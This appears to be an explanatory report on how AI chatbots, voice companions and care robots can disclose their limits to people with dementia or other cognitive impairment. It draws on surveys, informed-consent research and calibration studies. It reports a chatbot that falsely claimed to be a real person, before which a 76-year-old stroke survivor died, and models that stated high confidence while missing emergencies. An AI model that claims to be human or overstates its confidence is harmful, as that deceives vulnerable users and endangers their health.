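# How AI systems should disclose their limits to cognitively vulnerable users

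## The users, the systems and the limits they need to know about

Care robots, companion devices and health chatbots are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions, give reminders or keep people company. Some of their users are cognitively vulnerable, meaning that dementia, stroke, another illness, medication or disability has temporarily or permanently reduced their memory, attention, understanding or judgment. Old age alone does not make a user cognitively vulnerable. A disclosure is anything a system says or shows to tell the user about one of its limits, such as a spoken "I'm not sure" or a label reading "AI".

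Most chatbots already have a disclosure, typically a line of small print saying that the system can make mistakes. It is useful to a reader who notices it, understands it and remembers it at the right moment. Dementia can take away any of those abilities, so the disclosure may not help the person who most needs it. Researchers still largely don't know what would work better. They have tested few disclosures on people with cognitive impairment, and most of the evidence comes from healthy adults, so it may not apply to this group.

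### The users

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that does not yet prevent independent daily life. Someone with MCI may run a household without help but lose track of a long spoken answer. Dementia interferes with daily life and gets worse over time. In the mild stage, a person can often live alone but forgets recent conversations, repeats questions and has trouble with money or medicines. In the moderate stage, they need help with everyday tasks and may lose track of the date or where they are. By the severe stage, they often speak only a few words, and they need care around the clock.

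Dementia is also several diseases with different effects. The 2024 review *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* describes the common ones. Alzheimer's disease, the most frequent, causes memory lapses and trouble finding words, so a person may understand a warning but forget it within minutes. Vascular dementia, which follows damage to the brain's blood vessels, weakens judgment and planning, so a person may remember the warning but misjudge how much it matters. Dementia with Lewy bodies causes visual hallucinations and movement problems resembling Parkinson's disease. Frontotemporal dementia changes personality and behaviour and often affects people between 45 and 60, so a product that switched on extra safeguards only at 65 would miss many of them.

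A stroke acts suddenly, and its effects depend on where the damage is. Some survivors lose part of their language but can still reason, and they may understand a picture when they can't follow a spoken caveat. Others stop noticing one side of what they see, including any label placed there. Delirium is acute confusion that develops over hours or days, often with an infection, an operation or a new medicine. It mainly disrupts attention, fluctuates within a single day and usually resolves once doctors treat the cause, so device settings that suit someone one day may be wrong for them the next. Intellectual disability begins in childhood and limits reasoning, learning and practical skills. For people who have it, abstract wording, such as a percentage, is likely to be a bigger obstacle than forgetting. None of these diagnoses determines whether someone can make a particular choice, an ability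 that clinicians assess as decision-making capacity.

Most older people have neither dementia nor mild cognitive impairment (MCI). *Methodological adaptations for applying the Harmonised Cognitive Assessment Protocol diagnostic algorithm* gives results for 1,037 people aged 65 and over in a nationally representative sample from Northern Ireland. The researchers classed 6.2% as having dementia and 15.8% as having MCI, which leaves 78% with neither.

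Many older people are also wary of AI. The University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging surveyed 2,883 Americans aged 50 to 97 in February 2025, and 46% had very little or no trust in information that AI generates. Half were not confident that they could tell when it was wrong. But 70% of those who had used AI had at least some trust in it, compared with 34% of those who had not. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found a wider gap among adults of all ages when it asked about health information. Among people who had consulted AI about their physical health, 69% trusted it, compared with 18% of those who had not. Neither poll shows whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. Either way, the people who see a warning from an AI system are probably more trusting than the overall figures for older adults suggest.

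### The systems

Reviews of this field divide the technology into narrow categories. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (2026), for example, separates text chatbots, voice agents, systems that combine several channels, and socially assistive robots. Broader categories based on how a warning can reach the user are enough for disclosure.

Chatbots answer in text on a screen, so a user who loses track can reread the answer. Some are general, like ChatGPT, and others, like ChatGPT Health, handle medical questions. Voice companions include smart speakers, such as Amazon's Alexa devices, and tabletop companions built for older people, such as ElliQ. Users can't reread speech, so they have to remember what was said. Embodied care robots have a body that moves or responds to touch. They range from machines that prompt people through daily tasks to robot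 animals such as PARO, a furry seal that reacts to stroking and voices. PARO does not talk, so any explanation of what it is has to come from staff, relatives or a label.

Estimates of how many older people use these systems depend heavily on what the survey asked. Policy documents now cite a figure from AARP, the American association for people aged 50 and over, which found that AI use among adults over 50 rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from an online survey of 3,838 US adults in all, which AARP ran between 9 September and 6 October 2025. It covers more than chatbots, since only 19% used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 59% had no interest in them. In the same survey, 35% of people over 50 owned a home assistant. The survey also missed people who are not online, probably including many with dementia.

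At the other extreme, the Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative's *AARP Research Explores AI Awareness and Usage Among Older Adults* (2026) reports another AARP finding, that eight in ten people over 50 have used "some form of AI". The best source for chatbots alone is Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Chatbot use among adults aged 65 and over went from 12% in 2024 to 23% in 2026, though Pew changed the question's wording in between.

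| What people reported | Age group (US) | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used "some form of AI" | 50 and over | about 80% | Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative |
| Used a voice assistant in the past year | 50 and over | 51% | University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging |
| Use AI | 50 and over | 30% | AARP |
| Own a smart speaker that uses AI | 65 and over | 24% | Pew Research Center |
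| Ever use a chatbot | 65 and over | 23% | Pew Research Center |
| Use a chatbot for medical advice | 65 and over | 11% | Pew Research Center |
| Use a chatbot every day | 65 and over | 7% | Pew Research Center |
| Use a chatbot for companionship | 65 and over | 1% | Pew Research Center |

Older Americans are far more likely to ask a chatbot about their health than to use one for companionship. The table omits care robots because these surveys give no figure for them, and the only robot on Pew's list is a vacuum cleaner.

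### Use among people with cognitive impairment

None of these American surveys reports results separately for people with cognitive impairment, but a British one does. *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* (2026), from the University of Strathclyde, combines three small focus groups with an online survey of 286 people, whose average age was about 73. Of the 286, 194 had no neurological diagnosis and 92 were in the impaired group, mostly with mild cognitive impairment (44) or Alzheimer's disease (31). Carers answered for five of the 92.

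In this sample, 13.9% of unimpaired people and 14.1% of impaired people used generative AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, so a diagnosis did not keep people from using them. Nearly everyone in both groups used web search (98.9% and 96.7%). Lack of awareness was more of a barrier to chatbot use, since 32.9% of unimpaired non-users and 40.5% of impaired non-users had never heard of generative AI. More than two thirds of all non-users would consider trying it.

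Impaired and unimpaired people used the tools similarly, but impaired people found them harder to use. On a scale from 1 to 5, unimpaired chatbot users rated their ability to use the tool independently at 4.68 on average, and impaired users rated theirs at 4.00, though the second figure comes from only 13 people. The web search ratings come from much larger groups. One of the clear gaps there was in how well people could remember what they were looking for while searching, with unimpaired people averaging 4.8 and impaired people 4.0. Impaired people also felt lost more often (2.39 against 1.53).

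These are self-ratings, and people with memory loss can underestimate their memory loss. The sample is also favourable, because everybody in it had MCI or mild dementia at most, nearly all could complete an online questionnaire, and about four in ten had a university degree. The 14% is probably a poor guide to people with more advanced dementia, or to those who did not choose their device because a relative installed it.

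### Four kinds of limit

The most familiar limit is uncertainty about whether the answer is right. AARP cites an evaluation in *Nature Medicine* in which ChatGPT Health failed to recognise the seriousness of 51.6% of emergency scenarios, suggesting that people stay at home or book an appointment. The evaluation involved no real patients, but in AARP's February 2026 survey of 1,031 adults over 50, 41% of those who used AI had asked it a health question. In letters to AI companies that July, two members of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly, described how Joe Riley, aged 75, repeatedly delayed the cancer treatment his doctors recommended after relying on AI tools for advice. The senators mention no cognitive impairment, so this kind of harm evidently does not require it. Uncertainty differs from answer to answer, and a warning about it is only as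 good as the system's calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy.

Users also need to know that an AI system is not a person. In the Michigan poll, 92% of respondents wanted to know whether information came from a person or from AI. Mistaking a chatbot for a person can be dangerous. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old with possible cognitive difficulties after a stroke, died after setting out to meet a chatbot that had claimed to be real. Telling users that a system is a machine may not be enough. An 82-year-old man with MCI in the Strathclyde study knew that he was using a machine, yet he said he had to treat chatbots as "human beings who were more intelligent and more verbal than I was". Another participant in the impaired group wanted every AI-generated text and image to carry a symbol, for fear of becoming confused as the disease progressed.

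A capability boundary is the line between what a system can and cannot do. For example, a device may remind someone to take a pill but be unable to detect whether they swallowed it. Designers can usually specify this boundary before the product ships, because it depends on the sensors and connections they built in. Users have to guess where it is, and a fluent voice encourages them to overestimate what the system can do.

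Systems also need to disclose errors they have already made. The user may have believed the wrong answer, repeated it to a daughter or acted on it, so the disclosure has to undo the effects of the error. The same 82-year-old man had asked a chatbot about historical events he had taken part in. It gave a different account and then apologised for its incorrect facts. "So that confuses me a little bit," he said, adding that without his own memory of the events he would have believed everything the machine told him.

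### The chain a disclosure must survive

A disclosure can fail at any of the seven steps between a limit in the system and a safer action by the user.

1. The system detects the limit. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose with full confidence, there is nothing to disclose.
2. The system says it or shows it, at a point where it bears on what the user is doing.
3. The user hears or sees it. Deafness, a television in the background or a lapse of attention is enough to stop it here.
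4. The user understands it. "This information may not be accurate" is hard going for someone who has lost vocabulary.
5. The user believes that it applies to them. Clinicians call this appreciation: a person may repeat a warning word for word and still take it to be meant for other people.
6. The user remembers it for as long as it is needed, which could be ten seconds or the rest of the afternoon.
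7. The user acts on it, by checking the label, ringing the pharmacist or leaving the pill in the box.

Losses compound across the seven steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 90% chance of succeeding if the previous one did. The whole chain then has a 0.9⁷, or about 48%, chance of succeeding. If the chance for the memory step alone drops to 30%, the chance for the whole chain drops to 0.9⁶ × 0.3, or about 16%. Clearer wording helps at the fourth step, but even perfect wording would raise that 16% only to about 18%.

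Most discussion of disclosure doesn't cover whether users remember a system's limits and act on them. The senators reasonably asked companies how they assess whether older and disabled users understand what AI products can and cannot do, but they didn't ask about memory or action. A 67-year-old man in the Strathclyde focus groups, whose brain disease affects planning and self-control, was keen to take a course on AI but said "the problem is being able to remember."

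### The heart pill

A woman with mild dementia lives alone. One morning she asks the device in her kitchen, "Have I taken my heart pill today?" The device is connected to her pill box, and its only relevant information is that somebody opened the box at 8:05.

AARP's *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026) lists a smart pill bottle among the technologies for family carers, although even the most popular of those technologies reaches only about a quarter of carers. Such a sensor records only that the lid was opened. The woman may have swallowed the pill, put it on the table while the kettle boiled, or just looked inside to see what day it was. A neighbour may have opened the box to refill it. The reading is the same in every case, and her memory, which would normally settle the matter, has failed.

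If the device answers, "Yes, you took it at 8:05," when the pill is still on the table, she has no reason to look for it and misses the dose. Depending on the drug, that can leave her heart rhythm or blood pressure uncontrolled, or raise her risk of a clot. The same mistake can recur on other mornings without anyone noticing. If the device answers, "No, you haven't taken it," when she did swallow the pill at 8:05, she may take a second one. A double dose of a medicine that slows the heart or lowers blood pressure can make her faint and fall, and a double dose of a blood thinner can make her bleed.

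## What informed consent research shows about understanding and remembering a warning

An accurate answer to the woman's question about her heart pill would be something like "Someone opened your pill box at 8:05, but I can't tell whether you took the pill." There is little direct evidence on whether a person with dementia can use a sentence like that, but research on informed consent addresses a similar problem. Doctors must explain the risks before they treat patients or enrol them in a study, and researchers have spent decades measuring how much of the explanation people with Alzheimer's disease take in. Their results suggest that someone with mild dementia may well understand the sentence when she hears it, and that the bigger danger is that she will forget it before she reaches the pill box.

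### The four abilities

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso divide decision-making capacity into four abilities. Understanding means being able to put the doctor's explanation into one's own words. Appreciation means seeing that the explanation applies to oneself. Reasoning means comparing the options and working out their consequences. Expressing a choice means stating a decision clearly. A patient can have one of these abilities without the others. Legal tests of capacity use similar lists, with some differences in wording.

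In *The MacCAT-T*, Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi (1997) presented the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, an interview clinicians use to assess the four abilities. The clinician describes the patient's condition and a proposed treatment, then asks questions about both. An adequate answer scores 2 points, a partly adequate one 1 and an inadequate one 0. According to *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, the interview takes 15 to 20 minutes, and the maximum scores are 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. There is no total score or pass mark, so the clinician has to judge whether the patient's abilities are good enough for the decision at hand, with a higher standard for a risky operation than for a flu jab.

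A related interview for clinical research, the MacCAT-CR, has 21 questions, 13 of which test understanding. Both interviews are long for someone who tires easily. *Application of a Decisional Capacity Assessment for Older Research Participants* (Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes most such tools as lengthy and hard to use with cognitively impaired older people. The study used a shorter one, the University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC), which Jeste and colleagues (2007) introduced in *A new brief instrument for assessing decisional capacity for clinical research*. The UBACC has ten questions on understanding and appreciation, each worth up to 2 points. A trial protocol from Botswana, *A culturally adapted brief intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder*, gives the usual cut-off as 14.5 out of 20.

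### How people with Alzheimer's disease score

Kim and colleagues (2001), in *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, used the MacCAT-CR to assess whether 37 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease and 15 unimpaired carers could consent to an imaginary, fairly low-risk drug trial. Most carers got full marks. When the researchers set the cut-offs to match the judgments of three psychiatrists, 62% of the people with Alzheimer's fell below the cut-off on at least one ability. With stricter cut-offs based on the carers' scores, 84% did. The psychiatrists disagreed on a quarter of the cases, so even experts who have heard a whole interview can differ on whether someone has understood enough.

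Two later studies show which abilities suffer most. Palmer, Harmell and colleagues (2018), in *Multimedia Aided Consent for Alzheimer's Disease Research*, tested 114 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's and 134 unimpaired people. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, compared 30 people with early-stage Alzheimer's with 30 unimpaired people. The table gives mean scores, which for the 2018 study cover only the 33 people with Alzheimer's and 35 unimpaired people who heard about a lower-risk trial in the ordinary way.

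| Ability | Mild to moderate Alzheimer's (Palmer and colleagues) | Unimpaired (Palmer and colleagues) | Early Alzheimer's (Vossberg and colleagues) | Unimpaired (Vossberg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 11.5 of 26 | 22.6 of 26 | 5.08 of 6 | 5.50 of 6 |
| Appreciation | 4.2 of 6 | 5.2 of 6 | 3.97 of 4 | 4.00 of 4 |
| Reasoning | 5.6 of 8 | 7.3 of 8 | 7.27 of 8 | 7.53 of 8 |
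| Expressing a choice | 1.7 of 2 | 1.9 of 2 | 1.87 of 2 | 1.97 of 2 |

In the American study, the gap was widest in understanding, where people with Alzheimer's earned 44% of the points and unimpaired people earned 87%. In the German study, the two groups clearly differed only in understanding, and the difference was small.

The contrast between the studies comes partly from severity and probably partly from timing. Vossberg and colleagues gave the information during the interview. Palmer and colleagues explained the trial first, and then a second researcher asked the questions without repeating the explanation, so participants had to remember it. When that researcher went over whatever a person had missed and asked again, average understanding in the four Alzheimer's groups rose by about 3 to 5 points. Evidently, many of these people could understand a point just after hearing it.

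The near-perfect appreciation scores in the German study may be misleading. All 30 unimpaired people got full marks, so the questions may have been too easy to detect a mild problem. More than half of the patients also had a university degree. Vossberg and colleagues cite earlier work that used a different instrument and found impaired appreciation and reasoning in mild Alzheimer's.

### How "I may be wrong" fails

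If the kitchen device gives the woman its accurate answer, she may not understand the second half, and may take the box opening at 8:05 to mean that she took the pill. Or she may understand the whole answer and forget it within minutes. An understanding score doesn't distinguish between these failures, because a person who has forgotten an explanation and a person who never grasped it give the same blank answer. The German results suggest that memory and language both matter. Among the patients, understanding rose with the number of words they could recall after a delay (a correlation of 0.42) and the number of animals they could name in a minute (0.61). Palmer and colleagues argue that even people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's may lose new information within seconds, as soon as their attention shifts.

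A person can understand a warning without appreciating how it applies to her. Anosognosia, or unawareness of one's own impairment, is a common symptom of Alzheimer's disease and shouldn't be mistaken for stubbornness. A woman with anosognosia may agree that the device can't see the pill but say this doesn't matter because she remembers taking it. She understands the device's limit but doesn't know that her own memory can't make up for it. Any disclosure that asks the user to decide, such as "please check whether this is right", assumes that she knows how far to trust her own judgment. For this group, it is safer to direct the user to something external, such as the compartment for today's pill or the pharmacist's phone number.

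People without any impairment also fail to apply warnings to themselves. One example is the therapeutic misconception, the belief that a study is treatment chosen by a doctor for the patient's own good. In *Competence of Depressed Patients for Consent to Research*, Appelbaum, Grisso and colleagues (1999) worked with patients in a trial that set the frequency of their therapy sessions at random, without assessing what each patient needed. A patient in such a trial could repeat the word "random" and still assume that somebody had picked the schedule to suit her. The setting encourages this mistake because it includes a clinic, a clinician and a course of therapy, just as ordinary treatment does.

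A health chatbot may encourage a similar mistake. It asks about symptoms, uses medical words and sounds concerned, so a user can read "I am not a doctor" and still treat the conversation as a consultation. She may assume that it knows her medical history or would raise the alarm if something looked serious. This is an argument from analogy, which the consent studies described here did not test. If it is right, a clearer disclaimer won't help much, because the user already understands the words. She needs to hear that the chatbot hasn't examined her or seen her records, and that nobody will follow up.

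Reasoning can fail even when the user knows that the device may be wrong and that this concerns her. She still has to work out that she should look in the box before she takes another pill. A device can spare her that step by telling her to look in the box.

Of the abilities needed for consent, expressing a choice lasts best, so it is a poor sign of the others. Kim and colleagues found that only one person in their study failed on it, and they warned that some people lose the capacity to consent while keeping their "social graces". If the woman replies "All right, dear, thank you" to the device's warning, she may be being polite without having understood it.

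### Attempts to improve understanding

In *Interventions to improve research participants' understanding in informed consent for research*, Flory and Emanuel (2004) reviewed trials of ways to make consent easier to follow. They found that multimedia and better forms had only limited success. Having someone spend more time talking one-on-one with participants seemed to be the most effective method available. In an interview for *Study needed on consent process*, Emanuel suggested that ethics boards should ask anyone proposing a consent video to evaluate whether it worked.

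*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) updated that review with 39 randomised trials of 54 methods. It reports effects as standardised mean differences, which give the gap between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Method | Pooled effect on understanding (95% confidence interval) | Share of interventions with a significant improvement |
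|---|---|---|
| Shorter or clearer forms | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) | 41% |
| Extended discussion | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) | 50% |
| Multimedia | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) | 31% |
| Quizzes with feedback | not pooled | 33% |

The apparently large benefit of clearer consent forms is a poor guide to how much they would help older or ill people. In one trial, a simplified booklet raised healthy volunteers' scores from 64% to 85%. In another, with 235 elderly volunteers, simplified text made almost no difference (68% against 70%), and larger type did not help either. Scores rose from 71% to 74% among patients with heart disease, and from 67% to 69% in a mixed group with stroke, diabetes or sleep apnoea. None of the differences in the older or ill groups was statistically significant. Plain wording is still worth using because it places no burden on the reader, but these trials give no reason to expect much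 from it alone.

Repetition worked better, with elderly volunteers who retook a quiz up to three times if they got anything wrong scoring 89%, compared with 69% without the repeats. These volunteers were not a dementia sample. The review also includes an early relative of today's assistants, a computerised agent that explained a consent form. In a very small trial with 18 healthy volunteers, the agent hardly changed scores (42% against 39%).

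Only one of the multimedia trials in the review tested people with Alzheimer's disease or MCI. In that trial, Mittal and colleagues compared a narrated slideshow with an improved printed form in 35 people, 19 with Alzheimer's and 16 with MCI. The slideshow group scored 60% and the print group 52%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a trial of that size. *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity* (2020), a later review, also includes this trial.

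The trial by Palmer and colleagues is larger and comes closest to testing teach-back in dementia. Teach-back means asking a person to repeat a message in their own words and then explaining again whatever they missed. A research assistant showed each participant in the enhanced group short video clips about the study's purpose, procedures, risks, benefits and voluntary nature. After each clip, the participant explained the point back to the assistant. If the answer was incomplete, the assistant explained again or replayed the clip, up to three attempts in all. The other participants went through an ordinary consent form with an assistant who paused for questions.

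The enhanced method made no significant difference. Of the 50 people with Alzheimer's who received it, 33 still could not give a full answer on at least one of the five points at the third attempt, compared with 9 of 64 unimpaired people. Immediately afterwards, the Alzheimer's groups averaged 6.0 out of 10 with the enhanced method and between 5.4 and 5.9 without it. The researchers classed 46% as capable of consenting after the enhanced method and 31% after the ordinary one. That difference might be real, but the trial was too small to distinguish it from chance (p = 0.107).

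A similar procedure had helped people with schizophrenia. Palmer and colleagues suggest that the results differed because of forgetting. People with schizophrenia often have trouble learning something new but generally remember what they have learned, whereas people with Alzheimer's disease forget the new information, which better teaching can't do much to prevent.

In *A memory and organizational aid improves Alzheimer disease research consent capacity*, Rubright, Sankar and colleagues (2010) instead reduced how much participants had to remember. They gave people with Alzheimer's disease a one-page summary of the key facts, written for an American sixth-grader (about 11 or 12 years old), which they could keep in front of them while they answered the questions. Psychiatrists who did not know who had received the sheet judged 48% of the people with it capable of consenting, compared with 18%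 of those without it. This is the clearest success in the dementia trials described here, though slightly more than half of those with the sheet were still not judged capable. The aid improved understanding but had no effect on appreciation or reasoning. *Project DECIDE, part II* (2023), a German trial protocol, similarly reports that support for people with Alzheimer's had so far improved only understanding. The researchers planned to test whether talking to people at home rather than in a clinic improves their reasoning.

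Extra material can also get in the way of understanding. Vossberg and colleagues showed 14 of their 30 patients a brain scan, a diagram of the drug's effect and the drug's packaging. These patients averaged 4.85 out of 6 on understanding, compared with 5.27 for the 16 patients without the aids. The groups were too small to show that the aids did harm or that they had no benefit, but the researchers suspect that the scan and diagram were distracting or hard to follow. Everyone who tried the aids in a pilot had called them helpful, so a designer who only asks users whether they like a warning could wrongly conclude that it helps them understand.

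### Checking agreement again each time

All these trials treat consent as a single event that a person passes or fails. Dewing (2008), in *Process Consent and Research with Older Persons Living with Dementia*, observes that many people who would fail can still show what they want. Process consent therefore requires the researcher to establish agreement again at every meeting, and sometimes several times within one meeting.

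The method has five parts. First, the researcher asks staff or relatives for permission to approach the person, which does not count as consent on the person's behalf, and learns how the person looks and behaves when content. Second, the researcher assesses which choices the person can still make. Third, the researcher seeks initial consent in whatever form suits the person, which may be writing, single words, pictures or objects. In a study of wandering that involved filming, Dewing let participants handle the video camera. Fourth, the researcher keeps checking whether the person's behaviour still fits the original agreement. Fifth, the researcher gives staff feedback where necessary and helps the person settle back into the day.

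Throughout, the researcher asks three questions: how to know that this person is consenting, what sort of appreciation they have of that consent, and how they would show reluctance or object. The third is the most useful for device designers. A person who can no longer say "I'd like to stop" may turn away, fall silent or start fidgeting, and under process consent the researcher treats such signs as a refusal. Reading them requires knowing the person, since fidgeting may be normal for one person and a sign of distress in another.

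The evidence for process consent comes mostly from using it in practice. *A processural consent methodology with people diagnosed with dementia* describes eight participants with varied diagnoses and care needs who made and voiced decisions about taking part. The Alzheimer's Society's *Consent and capacity of people with dementia* recommends a version of process consent to organisations that want to involve people with dementia. Neither publication compares process consent with ordinary consent in a controlled study.

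A companion robot could apply the idea directly by ending a conversation or a recording when the user seems uneasy, even if she agreed to it yesterday. Safety warnings need more care. If the woman waves away the device's remark about her pill, it should stop pressing her, but it still can't tell whether she took the pill and must not start answering as if it could.

### What a device should do differently

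In these studies, people explained research and treatment, so the lessons for devices are inferences. The best-supported one is that a device should disclose a limit when it matters. A warning given during setup, or in a welcome message last month, has to be remembered, and memory is the ability that Alzheimer's disease damages first. When she asks about the pill, the kitchen device should say that it can't tell whether she took it. The words should also stay visible on a screen or on a card attached to the pill box. Rubright's participants did better with a sheet they could look at while answering, and a card serves the same purpose.

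A device should also make one point at a time. A consent form has to cover a dozen or more facts, and people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's earned fewer than half the points for understanding such a form. A kitchen device can mention only the limit relevant to the question and leave the others for later. No trial described here tested this on its own, but Vossberg and colleagues cite earlier dementia research that recommends giving mainly basic information and demanding less attention and memory.

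Most people with Alzheimer's did not retain the information after three explanations in one sitting, so there is little point in a long tutorial on the first day. It makes more sense for the device to repeat the short warning each time the woman asks about her pill, as if for the first time, because she may well not remember hearing it before.

The device should then check whether she has understood the warning. "Do you understand?" is a weak check because almost anyone can say yes. "What are you going to do about the pill now?" is better because she can answer sensibly only if she has understood the limit, applied it to this morning's pill and drawn the right conclusion. Software can run this kind of check. In *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions*, a digital tool for people with intellectual disability sent users back to the information after a wrong answer and gave them a second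 attempt.

The device should limit how many times it tries to explain a warning. A user who finally produces the right words after heavy prompting may only be repeating them. *Considerations for legal, ethical, and effective practice in dementia research* (2024) quotes an English judge on support that goes so far that a person is "simply carrying out the instruction of others". If a second explanation fails, a third probably won't help. The device should then do something that doesn't depend on her understanding, such as telling her not to take another pill yet and connecting her to a pharmacist or her daughter.

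### Where the analogy breaks down

The consent trials probably overestimate how well explanations work at home. Consent is usually a single event with a trained person in the room, who has set aside half an hour, turns off the television and notices a puzzled look. People use devices every day, usually with nobody watching, so a confused reply may go unnoticed for weeks. The trials also left out people with severe dementia. Palmer and colleagues, for example, accepted only people who scored at least 15 out of 30 on a standard test of mental state.

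In other ways the device has the easier task. It has to convey one sentence, while a consent form has pages, and the user needs to remember that sentence only until she has dealt with the pill. The device can also repeat the warning every day, which researchers seldom do when obtaining consent. But someone who hears the same warning every morning may stop listening to it, a problem that doesn't arise in a single consent interview. The consent trials can't show how soon this happens in people who forget having heard the warning before.

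The trials also measured answers to questions, and none of them tracked what people then did at home. A woman might explain the device's limit correctly and still take a second pill, or she might forget the explanation but avoid the second pill by following the card on the box.

Another difference is that if someone can't follow the explanation, a researcher can ask a relative to decide or leave the person out of the study. The device in the woman's kitchen has neither option, and she will ask it about the pill again tomorrow whether or not she understood today's answer.

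## How a system can estimate when it may be wrong

A system can warn a user that it may be wrong only if it can estimate how likely that is. Engineers call this estimate a confidence score, and there are several ways to get one from a language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots. None is yet reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding when a health chatbot should warn its user. These methods also score the answer to the question as the system received it, so they don't detect errors or omissions in the question itself, which matters a great deal for cognitively vulnerable users.

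### Calibration error

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by group size. A tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, use the standard formula:

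calibration error = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, and the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 75 right, and gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 58 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points, most of which comes from the answers given at 90% confidence.

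A calibrated system can still be useless for deciding which answers need a warning. This chatbot got 133 of its 200 answers right, or 66.5%. If it reported 66.5% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but a correct dose and a dangerous one would get the same score. Researchers call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination. They usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The constant score gets 0.5, while the chatbot's original scores, though overconfident, get about 0.60.

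Real models show the same split. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions. The smallest model was the best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but was among the worst calibrated. Developers can often repair calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, which in the example would bring the 90% down to 75%. But this kind of rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one still does. As *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) points out, it doesn't improve discrimination.

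### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A developer can average the probabilities of the chosen tokens and treat the result as confidence in the whole answer. This takes almost no extra computation.

However, the probability of the next token is not the probability that a claim is true. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning. The model split the phrase into five tokens. It gave the first, "Ant", a low probability, but the other four were then almost certain to follow, so the average probability was 0.754. Long drug names could inflate a score in the same way.

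Ren and colleagues compared 27 confidence methods by revealing between 1% and 100% of each patient's information and checking whether average confidence rose with accuracy. With the open model Llama-3.1, one common token-based score tracked accuracy almost perfectly on exam cases (a correlation of 0.98). On simulated conversations between doctors and patients, the correlation fell to 0.51, which could easily be chance with only six levels of information. Commercial models may not provide token probabilities, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues couldn't get them for GPT-5.

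### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) calls this the most practical option because it needs no access to the model's internals and gives a number people can read, though the numbers are poorly calibrated without further training.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried it on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In a second round, they replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

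| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Chose "insufficient information" once the right option was gone | Stated confidence in that round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.04 | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.12 | 38.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 0.19 | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.17 | 15.6% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.49 | 23.8% | 99.8% |

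GPT-5 was the only one of the five models that wasn't overconfident on ordinary questions. In the second round, its calibration error rose to 0.60. The test is a little unfair, because the question still contained all its clinical details and a model might reasonably pick the closest remaining option. But GPT-5's confidence fell far too little to match its drop in accuracy. Warning the models that the information might be incomplete also had little effect. The strongest warning lowered GPT-5's average confidence on the ordinary questions by about one point.

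A larger test of more recent models had more discouraging results. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on messages based on 112 invented psychiatric cases. Each message contained enough information to judge how urgent the case was. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately, and nearly all their other errors overstated the urgency. They rated their confidence as "high" in 95.6% of trials, including all 23 missed emergencies, so a warning triggered by low confidence would not have flagged any of them.

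*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) reports the same pattern in three models that assessed patients' own photographs of skin conditions. Their confidence ratings averaged 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 and barely changed between cases that dermatologists found easy and hard. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave the top confidence rating, it agreed with the dermatologists 67% of the time.

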